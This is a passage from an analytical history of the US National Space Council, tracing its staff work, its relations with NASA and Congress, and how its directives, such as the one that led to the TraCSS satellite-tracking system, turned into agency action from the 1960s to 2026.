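The Congressional Research Service describes the council as largely inactive under Humphrey, who seems to have had little interest in space. The guide to his papers, *Hubert H. Humphrey*, suggests that "inactive" is too strong, since the files include weekly council memorandums to the president. The staff kept reporting, but their reports may not have influenced anything. The Space Review concludes that the council mainly collected information by then. American Spacecraft's *Apollo Applications* shows that the difficult decisions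 were about money. Johnson wanted to keep the federal budget within $100 billion while paying for new social programmes, and in fiscal 1967 the White House declined to adequately fund NASA's plans for the years after the Moon landing.

### Agnew and the 1969 Space Task Group

Instead of using the council, President Nixon set up the Space Task Group in February 1969 to propose what NASA should do after the Moon landings. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it, with support from the White House science office. In September the group proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and, as a long-term goal, a human landing on Mars before the end of the century.

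Nixon did not adopt the programme. In March 1970 he said that space would have to compete with other national priorities, and he set no date for Mars. He approved the shuttle in January 1972, without the station it was meant to serve. Agnew, like Johnson in 1961, was vice president and led a review at the president's request. The difference was that Kennedy had asked for a project that could beat the Soviets and was willing to pay for it, while Nixon wanted to limit spending after the United States had won the race.

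A lack of staff probably does not explain why Nixon did not use the council. The Congressional Research Service states that the council had no dedicated staff when he took office in 1969, but this is hard to reconcile with the LBJ Presidential Library's *Welsh, Edward Cristy, 1909-1990*, which gives Welsh's term as executive secretary as 1961 to 1969. The Apollo 8 astronaut William Anders took over the post after leaving NASA in September 1969. In March 1972 he sent the White House a position paper on European participation in the post-Apollo programme.

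The council therefore had a head of staff for at least part of 1969 and again in 1972. These appointments do not show how many people worked under Welsh in January 1969, and the post may have been vacant before Anders arrived. But Nixon could appoint an executive secretary when he wanted one, so a shortage of staff does not explain why he gave the review to another body.

### The case for a different chair

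If access to the president matters so much, an official who sees him every day might make a better chair. Two commissions on military space proposed different ways of relying on the national security adviser, who runs the National Security Council's staff. In January 2001, the Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress had set up to review how the government managed national security space, recommended returning to the kind of interagency group that the adviser had led under Reagan. It did not explain why it preferred this to a space council, although some members reportedly thought the council had been too bureaucratic.

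The Allard Commission's 2008 plan to put the adviser in charge of a revived council went further. According to Vedda, it would also have given the council authority "to adjudicate disputes over requirements and resources". The council had only ever advised, so this was a much larger change than a new chair. The commission did not say why it preferred the adviser to the vice president either. The political scientist Joan Johnson-Freese later argued, in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the change would move space policy closer to the president's inner circle and to someone with a strong position among the security agencies.

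Logsdon argues in The Space Review that most vice presidents who chaired the councils were not close allies of the president and had no strong political base in Washington. They found it especially hard to influence military and intelligence agencies, because those agencies already dealt with the White House through the National Security Council (NSC). He proposes a small space office within the NSC, with a senior director and three or four others, at least two of them from outside the security agencies. A group of more senior officials would oversee it.

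The main objection is that the adviser has access to the president but little time for space. The Space Review found that when Reagan's National Security Council handled space policy, international crises quickly took priority. Security officials could also outvote NASA and the Commerce Department, the only two civilian agencies The Space Review counts among the group's formal members. A vice president usually has more time and can give civilian and commercial interests a fairer hearing, but may not be able to get the president to act. Logsdon accepted that a powerful vice president with a close interest in space might do as well as his proposed office, or better.

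In his 2008 campaign, Obama promised a council that would report directly to him instead of through the vice president, but his transition team decided that the National Security Council could do the job. In 2004, a presidential commission on space exploration had suggested that the chair be either the vice president or another senior White House official chosen by the president.

Letting the president choose the chair is the best of these designs if access is the main concern, because he knows whose advice he will take. The Congressional Research Service likewise suggests that the chair's interest in space and relationship with the president may matter more than the chair's title. But Vedda reports that the leaders of NASA and the Pentagon have opposed space councils since 1958, seeing them as a barrier between themselves and the president. They would object for the same reason to any chair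 who tried to control that access, however the chair was chosen.

### What the job offers a vice president

Most of a vice president's work depends on what the president assigns, so chairing a council gives vice presidents a visible subject of their own. Welsh said Kennedy wanted to give Johnson a distinct responsibility as well as speed up the space programme. Johnson accepted the role eagerly. Time's *L.B.J. in Orbit* describes him taking a task force's report home to Texas and returning with proposals for tighter government control and, if necessary, a crash programme to build rockets. Larsen thought Johnson probably found "fewer headaches and more fun" in space than in his other duties, which included civil rights and relations with the Senate.

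The political reward is less certain. collectSPACE (2023) quotes Glen Wilson, a former Senate aide to Johnson, as recalling that for years people saw Johnson as the one politician truly interested in the space programme. It also quotes Mark Updegrove, a former director of Johnson's presidential library, who considers his space legacy undervalued. People remember Kennedy's speech, though Johnson had gathered much of the support for it.

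A vice president who chairs the council risks making promises that only the president can keep. If Kennedy had rejected the Moon plan after 3 May, Johnson would have lost credibility with Kerr, whose help the administration needed in the Senate. Nixon set aside a programme that bore Agnew's name as chairman. Even a successful effort takes time that a vice president may need for other work. Larsen reports that Johnson could give the council only part of his attention because of foreign and domestic crises.

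A vice president who neglects the job of chairing the council faces very few consequences. Agencies that prefer to deal directly with the president have no reason to complain if the chair never calls a meeting.

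## How the council's staff dealt with NASA and Congress, 1989–1993

Vice President Dan Quayle took on the Space Council eagerly. He believed in American leadership in space and saw a "political dividend" in such a glamorous subject, according to *Going Beyond*, a NASA history of the period (Logsdon, 2024). But the council's small staff did most of the work, and it spent much of its four years trying to change NASA. It first promoted a new goal for the agency, a return to the Moon followed by a flight to Mars, and then organised outside reviews. Neither changed NASA much, but replacing the agency's administrator in 1992 had a larger effect.

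### What the staff did between meetings

In February 1989 Quayle chose Mark Albrecht, a 38-year-old Senate aide, as executive secretary. Albrecht had worked mainly on national security and knew little about the civilian space programme. Quayle thought NASA was relying on its achievements of the 1960s, and he hired Albrecht to bring major changes to the agency.

In January 1990 the council had to decide how to begin the Moon and Mars programme. To prepare for the decision, Pete Worden, an Air Force officer on Albrecht's staff, led a working group that included officials from the budget office and OSTP. The group described three options. The government could set landing dates and rely on existing technology. It could limit the annual growth of NASA's budget to 3, 5 or 7 per cent and accept whatever dates resulted. Or it could develop new technology before choosing vehicles and dates.

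The group preferred to start with technology, so the council's members spent most of their 18 January meeting on the remaining dispute, whether to announce a date for returning to the Moon. The Commerce and Transportation departments thought an early date might rule out better technology. NASA argued that public and congressional commitment would weaken without one.

The staff then turned the agreed points into a memorandum from Quayle to President Bush. Other White House offices reviewed it, and the budget office added a provision giving the departments of Defense and Energy major roles. Bush approved the recommendations on 16 February. Albrecht had drafted a separate memorandum about the disputed date, but nobody acted on it.

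The staff also wrote Quayle's talking points, lobbied for NASA's budget and received weekly reports on NASA's planning. The reports helped them see whether the agency was following their instructions, but the staff could not withhold its money if it wasn't. Albrecht apparently tried early on to take over shaping NASA's budget from the budget office, and failed.

The Space Review describes the council as "primarily a staff intensive activity", with only occasional meetings of senior officials. Logsdon's later history suggests that the members met fairly often but did not always discuss the most important decisions. They never met to consider the Moon and Mars programme before Bush announced it. On 14 July 1989 Quayle told them that press reports about the plan were "not quite accurate" and that the president was only thinking about his options, although a speech draft from the previous day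 already included both destinations.

### Landsat and the National Aerospace Plane

The council had its first successes within four months. Vedda reports that it received credit for saving two programmes. Landsat, a series of satellites that photograph the Earth's land surface, was running out of operating funds. The National Aerospace Plane, a project to develop an aircraft that could fly into orbit, faced opposition within the agencies responsible for it.

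It is hard to tell how much of this was the council's doing. Vedda does not explain who credited the council, what it did or what would have happened without it. The staff probably did little detailed analysis, because Albrecht spent much of March and April organising his office and at first had only two professional colleagues. But both programmes already existed, and saving them mainly required a decision to continue them. A vice president with the president's support could plausibly get that decision without making an agency change how it worked.

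The rescue does not seem to have settled Landsat's future. Bush announced a separate Landsat strategy in February 1992, nearly three years after the rescue, according to the chronology in the National Space Council's *Final Report to the President on the U.S. Space Program*, which Quayle sent to Bush in January 1993.

### The Space Exploration Initiative

The Moon and Mars programme, soon called the Space Exploration Initiative, required much more from NASA and Congress. Albrecht hoped that a demanding new goal would force NASA to rethink the space shuttle and its planned space station, Freedom. He wanted the agency to adopt the quick and cheap methods of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. Bush could announce the goal on 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. Albrecht kept the planning secret because a leak might embarrass Bush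 or force him to act before he was ready.

On 25 May Albrecht asked Richard Truly, then NASA's acting administrator, whether the agency could return people to the Moon by 2000. Truly, a former astronaut, had led the shuttle programme's recovery from the 1986 Challenger accident. He answered that NASA already had too much to do, but agreed the next morning after Quayle told him the White House was serious.

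Quayle then asked NASA to prepare options, apparently without giving it a budget limit or policy guidance. Logsdon thinks the council's staff lost control of the planning at this point. In eight days, a NASA team produced a plan that added missions to the Moon and Mars to everything the agency already intended to do. Under the plan, NASA's annual budget would rise from $13 billion to more than $33 billion by 2010. Albrecht thought the plan protected NASA's existing programmes to the detriment of the new one, but he had no time to develop another before the anniversary.

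The proposal's cost drew warnings before the speech. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, ruled out any new money for the first year. Representative Bob Traxler, whose subcommittee controlled NASA's budget, told the planners, "We can't afford this." On 16 July Roger Porter, a domestic policy adviser to Bush, put the cost at about $600 billion and questioned whether the proposal would be credible.

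Bush went ahead on 20 July. He proposed completing Freedom in the 1990s, returning to the Moon "to stay" in the new century, and then sending people to Mars. He gave no costs or dates, and asked the Space Council to work out the money, staff and timetable.

NASA nevertheless produced the first detailed plan, known as the 90-Day Study. Albrecht wrote that Quayle had requested it, while Truly remembered it as NASA's own idea. Aaron Cohen, director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, led the work, and about 450 people contributed. Albrecht repeatedly asked for real alternatives, including a cheap one, but in November NASA offered five schedules that used essentially the same vehicles and relied on the shuttle and Freedom.

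The estimates ranged from $471 billion to $541 billion. Under the most expensive schedule, building and operating a Moon outpost would cost $308 billion through 2025, and a Mars outpost another $233 billion. NASA's budget would have to double within a decade and stay at that level for 25 years.

NASA could fairly reply that it had followed the president's speech, which put the space station Freedom first. The council's staff had asked for something different, but Albrecht never set up the small White House planning group he had proposed in July, so he depended on NASA to design a programme meant to change NASA.

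Albrecht responded by having a rival plan presented at the council's meeting on 17 November. Lowell Wood, a physicist at a government weapons laboratory, told the members that inflatable spacecraft could put people on Mars in less than ten years for less than $10 billion, about a fiftieth of NASA's lowest estimate. Albrecht wrote that he had telephoned Truly the day before to warn him. Truly did not remember the call, believed that Albrecht had set out to humiliate him, and wrote that "all trust was lost." The council told NASA to remove the cost estimates before publishing its study, but the figures became widely known anyway.

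For fiscal 1991 Bush requested $188 million for the initiative, just over one per cent of NASA's proposed $15.2 billion budget. He met congressional leaders on 1 May 1990 to argue for it, and ten days later set a goal of reaching Mars by 2019. Traxler's subcommittee removed all the money in June, and Senate appropriators did the same in September. The final law provided $15 million for studies. NASA may have contributed to the defeat. Representative Robert Walker, a Republican, said NASA officials had told the appropriators they disagreed with the president about the initiative.

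Better staff work might not have saved the Space Exploration Initiative. The government was running large deficits and, unlike in 1961, there was no Soviet achievement to answer. But secrecy and haste prevented a normal policy review, which could have exposed these problems before Bush publicly committed to the initiative.

### What the outside reviews found

In late June 1990 NASA announced that the new Hubble Space Telescope had a faulty mirror and, two days later, that fuel leaks had grounded the shuttles. Quayle and Albrecht used the embarrassment to obtain an outside review of the whole agency. Norman Augustine, the head of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, chaired the twelve-member review committee. To spare Truly's feelings, Quayle let the committee report through him, but the council's staff recruited most of its members.

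On 10 December, the Augustine committee reported that NASA was trying to do too much and sometimes shaped projects to keep its workforce employed, but that the programme was in better condition than its critics claimed. An early draft had ranked human exploration last among five areas of work. Budget director Richard Darman warned that ranking it last could lead to its cancellation, so the members kept science first and left the other areas unranked. They recommended Mars as a long-term goal, with the pace depending on available money.

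A second review, by the Synthesis Group under former astronaut Thomas Stafford, looked for better ways to reach the Moon and Mars. Only a few of the group's members came from NASA. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, collected 1,697 ideas for it from individuals, companies and universities. In June 1991 the group proposed four programmes that differed mainly in what astronauts would do after they arrived. It called for a powerful new rocket and nuclear propulsion, neither of which was a new idea, and gave no cost estimates. The group found no remarkable shortcut, which supported NASA's engineers and undermined the staff's belief that much better technology was already available.

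According to the Congressional Research Service, senior NASA officials strongly resented the council's interventions in the agency's daily management. When Quayle visited NASA's headquarters in February 1990, deputy administrator J. R. Thompson asked whether NASA or the council was in charge of coordinating the initiative. Quayle told him and Truly to "knock this paranoia off".

The staff believed that NASA would not change without outside pressure. In 1988, the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, had called the agency "an aging institution" with a culture that resisted change. Augustine told Albrecht in September 1990 that Truly and his managers thought NASA was fine, while people outside it saw fundamental problems.

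The staff therefore had good evidence about NASA's organisation but a weaker case on engineering. They also had no reliable way to enforce their views. Albrecht complained that NASA largely ignored the Augustine report, yet the White House requested double-digit increases in NASA's budget for both fiscal 1991 and 1992.

### How Truly lost his job

By late 1991 Albrecht had decided that NASA would not change under Truly. Sununu, who had shielded Truly from the council's criticism, resigned as chief of staff on 4 December. Two weeks later Quayle and Albrecht consulted three former NASA administrators, who all thought Truly should go. Bush reluctantly agreed.

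Accounts differ on whether the removal belongs to 1991 or 1992. The Space Review dates the staff's successful effort to persuade Quayle and Bush to 1991, but Truly left the following year. Logsdon's later history gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 December 1991 | Quayle tells Truly that Bush is considering a change and suggests an ambassadorship |
| 7 February 1992 | Samuel Skinner, the new chief of staff, confirms that Bush wants a resignation letter |
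| 10 February | Truly hands Bush the letter |
| 12 February | The White House announces the resignation |
| 9 March | Bush nominates Daniel Goldin |
| 1 April | Goldin takes office, a day after Truly's departure |

The delay arose partly because Truly doubted that Quayle spoke for the president and went to Skinner to check. Bush then had to approve the decision again. When Truly finally asked Bush for a reason, Bush told him to talk to Quayle. As the council's chair, Quayle could remove an agency head only because the president was willing to confirm the decision when the agency head went around Quayle.

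Albrecht had put Goldin, an executive at the aerospace company TRW, on the list of candidates. Goldin had worked on missile defence and favoured cheaper, faster projects. He was also a registered Democrat, which helped because Democrats held the Senate majority. President Clinton kept him on after failing to find a suitable successor, and Goldin ran NASA until November 2001, almost nine years after the council had closed.

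Goldin reorganised NASA's headquarters and promoted cheaper robotic missions, but he did not transform its human spaceflight culture. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators concluded that this culture was still strong enough to resist outside pressure. Logsdon credits Quayle and Albrecht with making much of NASA's reform possible by choosing Goldin. But Clinton deserves some of the credit, since Goldin served only nine months under Bush.

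### The problem with borrowed staff

Congress had authorised seven staff positions, but when Albrecht arrived the budget office had not budgeted for their salaries, so he had to borrow people from other organisations. Vedda reports that only the executive secretary and the director for commercial space belonged to the Executive Office, and that the rest were on temporary assignment from agencies with an interest in space. The Space Review describes six statutory positions plus several detailees. The two accounts may refer to different dates, or one may count authorised positions and the other filled ones.

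Staff on loan from agencies give a council expertise that it could not afford to hire. But they usually expect to return to their agencies, so they have a reason to protect those agencies' interests. According to Vedda, the disputes the council was supposed to settle reappeared among its staff, who also came into conflict with the executive secretary. He gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how often these conflicts affected a decision.

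Worden's role shows how a detailee's background could influence the options the council considered. He had worked with Wood's team on missile defence, and Logsdon thinks he probably encouraged the offer of Wood's plan. This brought the ideas of one professional circle into a dispute over NASA's future, though it did not necessarily serve the Air Force.

Few of the council's staff had influence inside NASA. George Abbey, a longtime manager at the Johnson Space Center, joined them only after the Synthesis Group's report came out in June 1991. Albrecht later said that the council could not communicate effectively with NASA until then, two years after Bush's speech. Vedda recommends a dedicated staff to avoid disputes between agencies, and the effect of Abbey's arrival suggests that this staff would also need people who know those agencies well.

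### Why Congress came to distrust the council

Members of Congress had wanted a council partly because the Reagan-era committee it replaced was too secretive. But Albrecht's staff secretly planned the largest space proposal in decades. Quayle and Truly briefed the responsible members of Congress a week before Bush's speech but did not seek their advice on what to propose.

Relations worsened when the staff tried to collect new ideas for the initiative. In early 1990 congressional aides held up the few million dollars needed for this work, which later supplied ideas to the Synthesis Group. The council's staff thought the aides feared that the work would "stir up" engineers to lobby for the programme. Bush had to intervene before the money became available.

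Vedda writes that members of Congress came to see the council as a way for the White House to take control of space policy from them and NASA. They asked for more access to its work and for Senate confirmation of the executive secretary, a requirement Congress had given up in 1988 to get the council established. In September 1990 the Senate appropriations subcommittee responsible for NASA voted to cut the council's operating funds by 40 per cent, and the full committee upheld the cut.

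The distrust had causes besides secrecy. Traxler's subcommittee also funded veterans' programmes and public housing, so new money for the Moon would have competed with both. Many members had also recently fought to protect the shuttle and the space station Freedom, which the staff wanted to reshape. The House science committee, which did not have to find the money for the council's proposals, still considered the council effective in 1994.

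### What the council could claim

Keith Hall, the Air Force official who blamed separate funding and jurisdictions for poor cooperation, acknowledged in 1998 that the council had been a useful forum. But he told Congress that the council had no easy way to carry out the measures it identified. The initiative supports his point, because the council could recommend work for NASA, Defense and Energy but could not move money between them or make Congress provide more.

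The council also had little effect on military and intelligence programmes. The Space Review found no evidence that its staff played an activist role in national security space, although supporters of civilian space had worried when Bush appointed Albrecht that his and Quayle's security backgrounds would lead them to favour military programmes.

The staff had more success with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they took the lead in approaching the new government about commercial and official cooperation. In June 1992 Bush and President Boris Yeltsin signed an agreement that set a framework for joint space projects. Discussions that year also led to an agreement for a Russian cosmonaut to fly on the shuttle and an American astronaut to visit the Mir space station.

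Brian Dailey, who had succeeded Albrecht as executive secretary in 1992, defended the council before a House subcommittee on 2 February 1993, soon after the council stopped work. The hearings drew many new members whose districts depended on the aerospace industry, according to FYI's *House Space Subcommittee Reviews Space Council Reports* (1993). Dailey admitted that the council had not always been effective, but argued that no government so large could have a perfect policy process. He described the council's legacy as seven presidential space directives, several other decisions and policy statements, and six major nonpartisan assessments.

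This was a lot for a small staff to produce, but it does not show how much the agencies changed. In one of the directives, issued on 13 March 1992, Bush set out a strategy for the Space Exploration Initiative and told NASA to create a joint exploration office with staff from other agencies. The initiative had a budget of only $32 million at the time, and NASA closed its exploration office during the Clinton administration.

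## How council decisions became agency action, 2017–2025

Like the council Clinton had let lapse, the one Trump revived in 2017 could advise agencies but not command or fund them. Its record is easier to follow because it met in public and much of its work ended in numbered presidential directives. Under Vice President Pence, it could go from a question to a signed directive in under four months. Agencies then needed years to turn a directive into a new rule or a working service, and some never got the money.

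### The steps between a question and a result

Scott Pace, a space policy scholar at George Washington University, ran the council's staff from July 2017 until the end of 2020. Pace (2022) writes in his CV that he worked directly for Pence with "a small White House staff" and led the agencies in drafting directives, presidential memoranda and executive orders. The staff included detailees from several agencies, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Scott Pace Departing White House National Space Council Today*.

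Before the members met, the staff sent a draft to the agencies concerned for interagency clearance, in which agency officials could object to anything that touched their powers or budgets. After the president signed a directive giving each agency its tasks, an agency that needed money still had to persuade the budget office to request it and Congress to provide it.

The public meetings were partly for show. The first, held at an aviation museum in Virginia in October 2017, featured testimonials from space experts, as the White House's *To the Moon and Beyond* recounts. That day, members adopted a recommendation on returning to the Moon, and Trump signed a directive two months later. He signed another directive during the third meeting, in June 2018, so the agencies must have agreed on its text beforehand. The meetings probably helped most by giving officials a deadline for settling their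 disagreements.

The main obstacle in these years therefore came after clearance, as former officials warned in SpacePolicyOnline's *Advice for the National Space Council from Policy Insiders*. One speaker pointed out that President Obama's 2010 space policy recognised the need to spend more on protecting satellites, but the money arrived six years later. The speaker complained that officials fussed over commas and forgot the budget spreadsheets. Richard DalBello, who later ran the Commerce Department office responsible for satellite traffic, called the policy process "self congratulatory".

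Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, said in 2017 that "we have enough people giving us guidance". He thought the council could help most by influencing Congress and the budget, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The budget director was a member of the council, which gave the council's staff a channel to the budget office, but the director did not have to request money for everything the council recommended.

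### Seven directives and what followed

The council held eight public meetings under Pence. Trump signed seven space policy directives, the last two weeks after Pace left. The table is based mainly on SpacePolicyOnline's list and the council's final report, *Renewing America's Proud Legacy of Leadership in Space* (2021).

| Directive | What Trump ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, December 2017 | NASA to return people to the Moon, then go on to Mars | NASA's Artemis programme, which Biden continued; no landing yet |
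| 2, May 2018 | Simpler licensing of launches and Earth-imaging satellites; a higher rank for Commerce's space office | New imaging rule in May 2020 and launch rule in October 2020; the office was still inside a Commerce agency in December 2025 |
| 3, June 2018 | Commerce to take over satellite-tracking services for civil and commercial operators | A system in pilot use in August 2026 |
| 4, February 2019 | The Pentagon to draft a law creating a Space Force | Congress created the Space Force in December 2019 |
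| 5, September 2020 | Agencies to promote cybersecurity principles for space systems | Guidance for government and industry; effect hard to measure |
| 6, December 2020 | A strategy for nuclear power and propulsion in space | Trump set a new goal in 2025, a Moon reactor ready for launch by 2030 |
| 7, January 2021 | An updated policy on GPS and other satellite navigation | Left to the Biden administration, which took office days later |

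The second directive shows how a council can get results without much new money. The Commerce and Transportation departments already had the legal power and staff to license satellites and launches. The president's directive gave them the push they needed to rewrite their rules. Commerce published its rule just under two years later. The rule removed most limits on how companies could operate licensed imaging satellites and barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence.

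Raising the rank of Commerce's space office was harder. The department asked Congress for a larger budget and for a law that would let the office report directly to the secretary. More than seven years after the directive, SpacePolicyOnline still described the office as part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Commerce's weather and ocean agency.

The Space Force was the largest change, and the one for which the council deserves the least credit. Trump publicly told the Pentagon in June 2018 to start creating the new service, eight months before he signed the fourth directive. The service still needed a law, which Congress passed with votes from both parties. By the end of 2020, the Space Force had more than 16,000 military and civilian personnel, according to the National Space Council. The president's personal interest, the Pentagon's very large budget and willing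 legislators all helped, and few other space policies had all three.

The final report is the White House's account of its own success. It covers achievements such as the first crewed SpaceX flight in May 2020, which was part of a NASA programme that had begun well before Trump took office. Pace made more modest claims when he left, telling SpacePolicyOnline that the administration might not have got everything it wanted but had "advanced the ball". He regretted that Congress had not passed a commercial space bill.

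Published rules, agency budgets and current use of the resulting service are better measures of effectiveness than meetings or directives alone. Satellite tracking is the best case for applying these measures because the work spanned three presidential terms.

### Satellite tracking: quick to order, slow to build

Satellites and fragments of old ones travel so fast that a small piece can destroy a spacecraft, and each collision creates more fragments. The military tracks these objects mainly to watch for threats. In 2010, Air Force units also began warning other operators of possible collisions. US Space Command publishes data on about 47,000 objects, according to *US Space Command begins dual-track operations of spaceflight safety services* in The Torch, an Air Force publication. As companies launched thousands of satellites, this free service took up more of the military's time.

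In February 2018 Pence told Pace to work out a strategy with the council's members. Trump signed Space Policy Directive 3 on 18 June. Under it, the Pentagon would maintain the authoritative catalogue of space objects, and Commerce would deal with civil and commercial operators. Commerce would provide basic data and warnings free of direct user fees, and companies could sell more advanced services.

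The agencies had settled which of them should do the work in less than four months. The Pentagon wanted to give it up and Commerce wanted to take it on, which no doubt helped. But Commerce had no system for warning satellite operators, and its space office was tiny. Congress also had to be convinced that Commerce was the right place, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA’s TraCSS Space Traffic System*. Legislators asked the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises the government on management, to compare the candidates. It recommended Commerce's office in August 2020, more than two years after the directive.

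By January 2021 Commerce was setting up a presence at the military's space operations centre in California and building a store of tracking data. President Biden kept the directive, but the office then went fifteen months without a permanent head. The council existed throughout this period but could not make up for the vacancy, because only someone at Commerce could hire the engineers, sign the contracts and defend the budget.

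The office made progress after DalBello took over in 2022. By 2024 it had a budget of $65 million, and that September it began testing its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) on schedule. The first users received automated messages about possible collisions. SpaceX became the tenth beta user, and the office expected a full release in January 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*.

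Money was the deciding factor from then on, because running a service costs more than agreeing on a policy. The council's own budget was $1.925 million in fiscal 2025, about 3 per cent of what Commerce's space office needed, mainly to carry out this one directive.

### The White House turns against its own directive

In 2025, the Trump administration proposed ending TraCSS, which Trump had ordered in his first term. Internal memos in April revealed plans to push the system into the private sector, and the fiscal 2026 budget proposal made this official, as Payload's *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program* reports. The proposal would give the office $10 million. The administration argued that the government had "satisfied" the intent of Directive 3, according to Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space office at risk of cuts* (2025). Layoffs had already removed much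 of the office's staff.

This argument is hard to accept, since the system was still in testing and the military was still providing the service. Some companies do sell good tracking data, so there was a reasonable case for buying more from them, but the administration had not shown that private services could replace a free basic one.

Industry associations representing hundreds of companies asked Congress to reject the plan, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Aerospace Industry Urges Congress Not to Kill TraCSS*. Both chambers' spending committees agreed to restore money for the programme. The Senate committee proposed $60 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce’s TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025). The office eventually received $52.5 million for 2026. A letter against the cuts, published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cites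 a Bloomberg report that Trump had clawed back some of the 2025 funding.

No working council existed in 2025 to point out that the budget contradicted the directive. A council might have given Commerce and the Pentagon a place to object, but it could not have forced the White House to request more money. In 1990 Congress refused to pay for the Moon and Mars programme that the council and President Bush wanted. This time Congress paid for a council policy that the White House no longer wanted to fund, which shows that a directive can gain defenders once companies start to rely on it.

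Trump changed the rule on free services in December 2025, in the order that also closed the council. The White House's *Executive Order 14369* (2025) amends four passages of Directive 3, which now makes these services available "for commercial and other relevant use". The new wording removes the obstacle to charging a fee but does not impose one. The Office of Space Commerce's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Ensuring American Space Superiority*, does not mention the change.

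Pace told SpacePolicyOnline that the changes "look fine", but that officials would have to define a "basic service" more precisely and explain how the government would handle its data. The case for charging is that satellite companies can afford it, and that private tracking firms struggle to sell what the government gives away. The case against charging is that an operator who goes without warnings to save money puts other satellites nearby at risk, so free basic warnings protect other operators too. Charging only for advanced services would avoid most of this problem.

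For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $11 million for the office, about 80 per cent less than it had in 2026. Taylor Jordan, the office's director, told a House subcommittee that the work would continue anyway, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. He said the office was considering fees and had not decided whether the government or a contractor should own the system. An industry source told FedScoop that TraCSS was already effectively operational and that companies were waiting for a decision.

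TraCSS has kept growing. In June 2026 it had 52 pilot users, which together had more than 11,125 satellites (Office of Space Commerce, *"Pilot User" Map*, 2026). The British and Australian governments also had accounts. The satellite count is probably a poor measure of how widely operators have adopted the system, since SpaceX alone has thousands. By late August more than 70 satellite owners had joined, but budget uncertainty had kept the system in pilot mode (Jewett, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, 2026).

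Space Command is meanwhile running its own service in parallel until both sides agree that Commerce is ready. The Pentagon has still not fully handed over the work, eight years after Trump told it to. Running two services is inconvenient for the Pentagon, but it makes sense for satellite operators because they would otherwise depend on a system that the White House has twice declined to fund properly.

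SpaceX has also begun offering its own tracking data through a service called Stargaze. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils Stargaze space tracking system* (2026) reports that a former government expert thought this could affect other tracking companies and TraCSS. But Stargaze covers only the lower orbits, and DalBello welcomed it while insisting that a civil system was still necessary. A private service might meet part of the need, though SpaceX would then be supplying safety data to its competitors.

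### The Moon landing planned for 2024

Commerce knew how to do its task but lacked the money. NASA faced a harder problem in March 2019, when the council gave it a date for a Moon landing but NASA had no lander.

NASA had been planning to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. At the council's fifth meeting, in Huntsville, Alabama, Pence announced that they would land by 2024, and the members unanimously adopted a recommendation to that effect. The landing would be near the south pole, and a lasting human presence would follow by 2028. Trump had signed the first directive, which set no date, more than a year earlier, so the council was adding a deadline to an existing policy.

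In 1961 Johnson gathered cost estimates, a technical plan and the support of leading senators before Kennedy announced a goal. In 2019 much of this work came after Pence's speech announcing the goal. The White House asked Congress for an extra $1.6 billion seven weeks later. NASA chose three companies to design landers in April 2020, thirteen months after the speech, and they were still refining their concepts in January 2021, according to the National Space Council. For fiscal 2021 Congress provided $850 million for landers, about a quarter of what NASA had requested.

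The final report says, accurately, that NASA's budgets in these years were among its largest since the 1960s. But a large total does not help much if the part of the program that determines the schedule is underfunded. Even full funding might not have been enough, because companies would still have had to design, build and test a lander for astronauts in less than five years. SpacePolicyOnline reported that most observers considered the date unrealistic. Trump also questioned the need for Moon landings even as he brought the date forward.

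The landing slipped to 2027 under Biden. Setbacks with SpaceX's Starship, which NASA had picked as the lander, then cast doubt on that date too. In 2025 Sean Duffy, the acting head of NASA, reopened the lander contract to see whether another company could be faster, and promised a landing before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump's December 2025 order set the target at 2028, which had been NASA's target before Pence's speech in Huntsville.

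The administration's budget requests have not matched this ambition. It requested $18.8 billion for NASA in fiscal 2027, and a House committee approved $24.4 billion, the same as the year before, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The committee protected human spaceflight by taking $1.3 billion from science, so cuts to NASA's other work are helping to fund the Moon programme.

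The goal of returning to the Moon has outlasted Pence's deadline. Two presidents from different parties kept the goal, and members of both parties in Congress want Americans to land before China does. The deadline may have led NASA to award contracts sooner, though it is impossible to know how fast the agency would have moved without it. A council can give agencies lasting direction, as the first directive did, but it needs a costed plan before it sets a date. Without one, the agency will spend years explaining predictable delays.

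### The council under Harris

Vice President Harris became chair in 2021 and held three meetings, in December 2021, September 2022 and December 2023. Pence had held eight in a little over three years. Biden signed no numbered directives comparable to Trump's seven. By these measures Harris's council did much less, but it also had less need for new policy because Biden kept most of what Trump had signed.

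Chirag Parikh, a former National Security Council official, became executive secretary in August 2021. The law allowed him the same seven staff positions as his predecessors, but Biden expanded the council to twenty members, up from fifteen in 2020. Having to consult more agencies on each draft may have slowed the work, although Harris's many other duties are an equally plausible reason for the small number of meetings.

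The clearest result was a US commitment not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Russia had blown up one of its own satellites in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. At her first council meeting two weeks later, Harris asked for proposals on responsible military behaviour in space. She announced the commitment in April 2022. That December, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on other countries to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it.

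The commitment took more than four months, slightly longer than the satellite-tracking directive. The government could carry it out at once, without new staff, law or budget, because it only had to refrain from doing something. The commitment probably changed American conduct very little, because the United States had not destroyed a satellite in this way since 2008. Its value lay in persuading other countries, but it did not persuade the two that mattered most. It is also a political promise, which a later president can withdraw.

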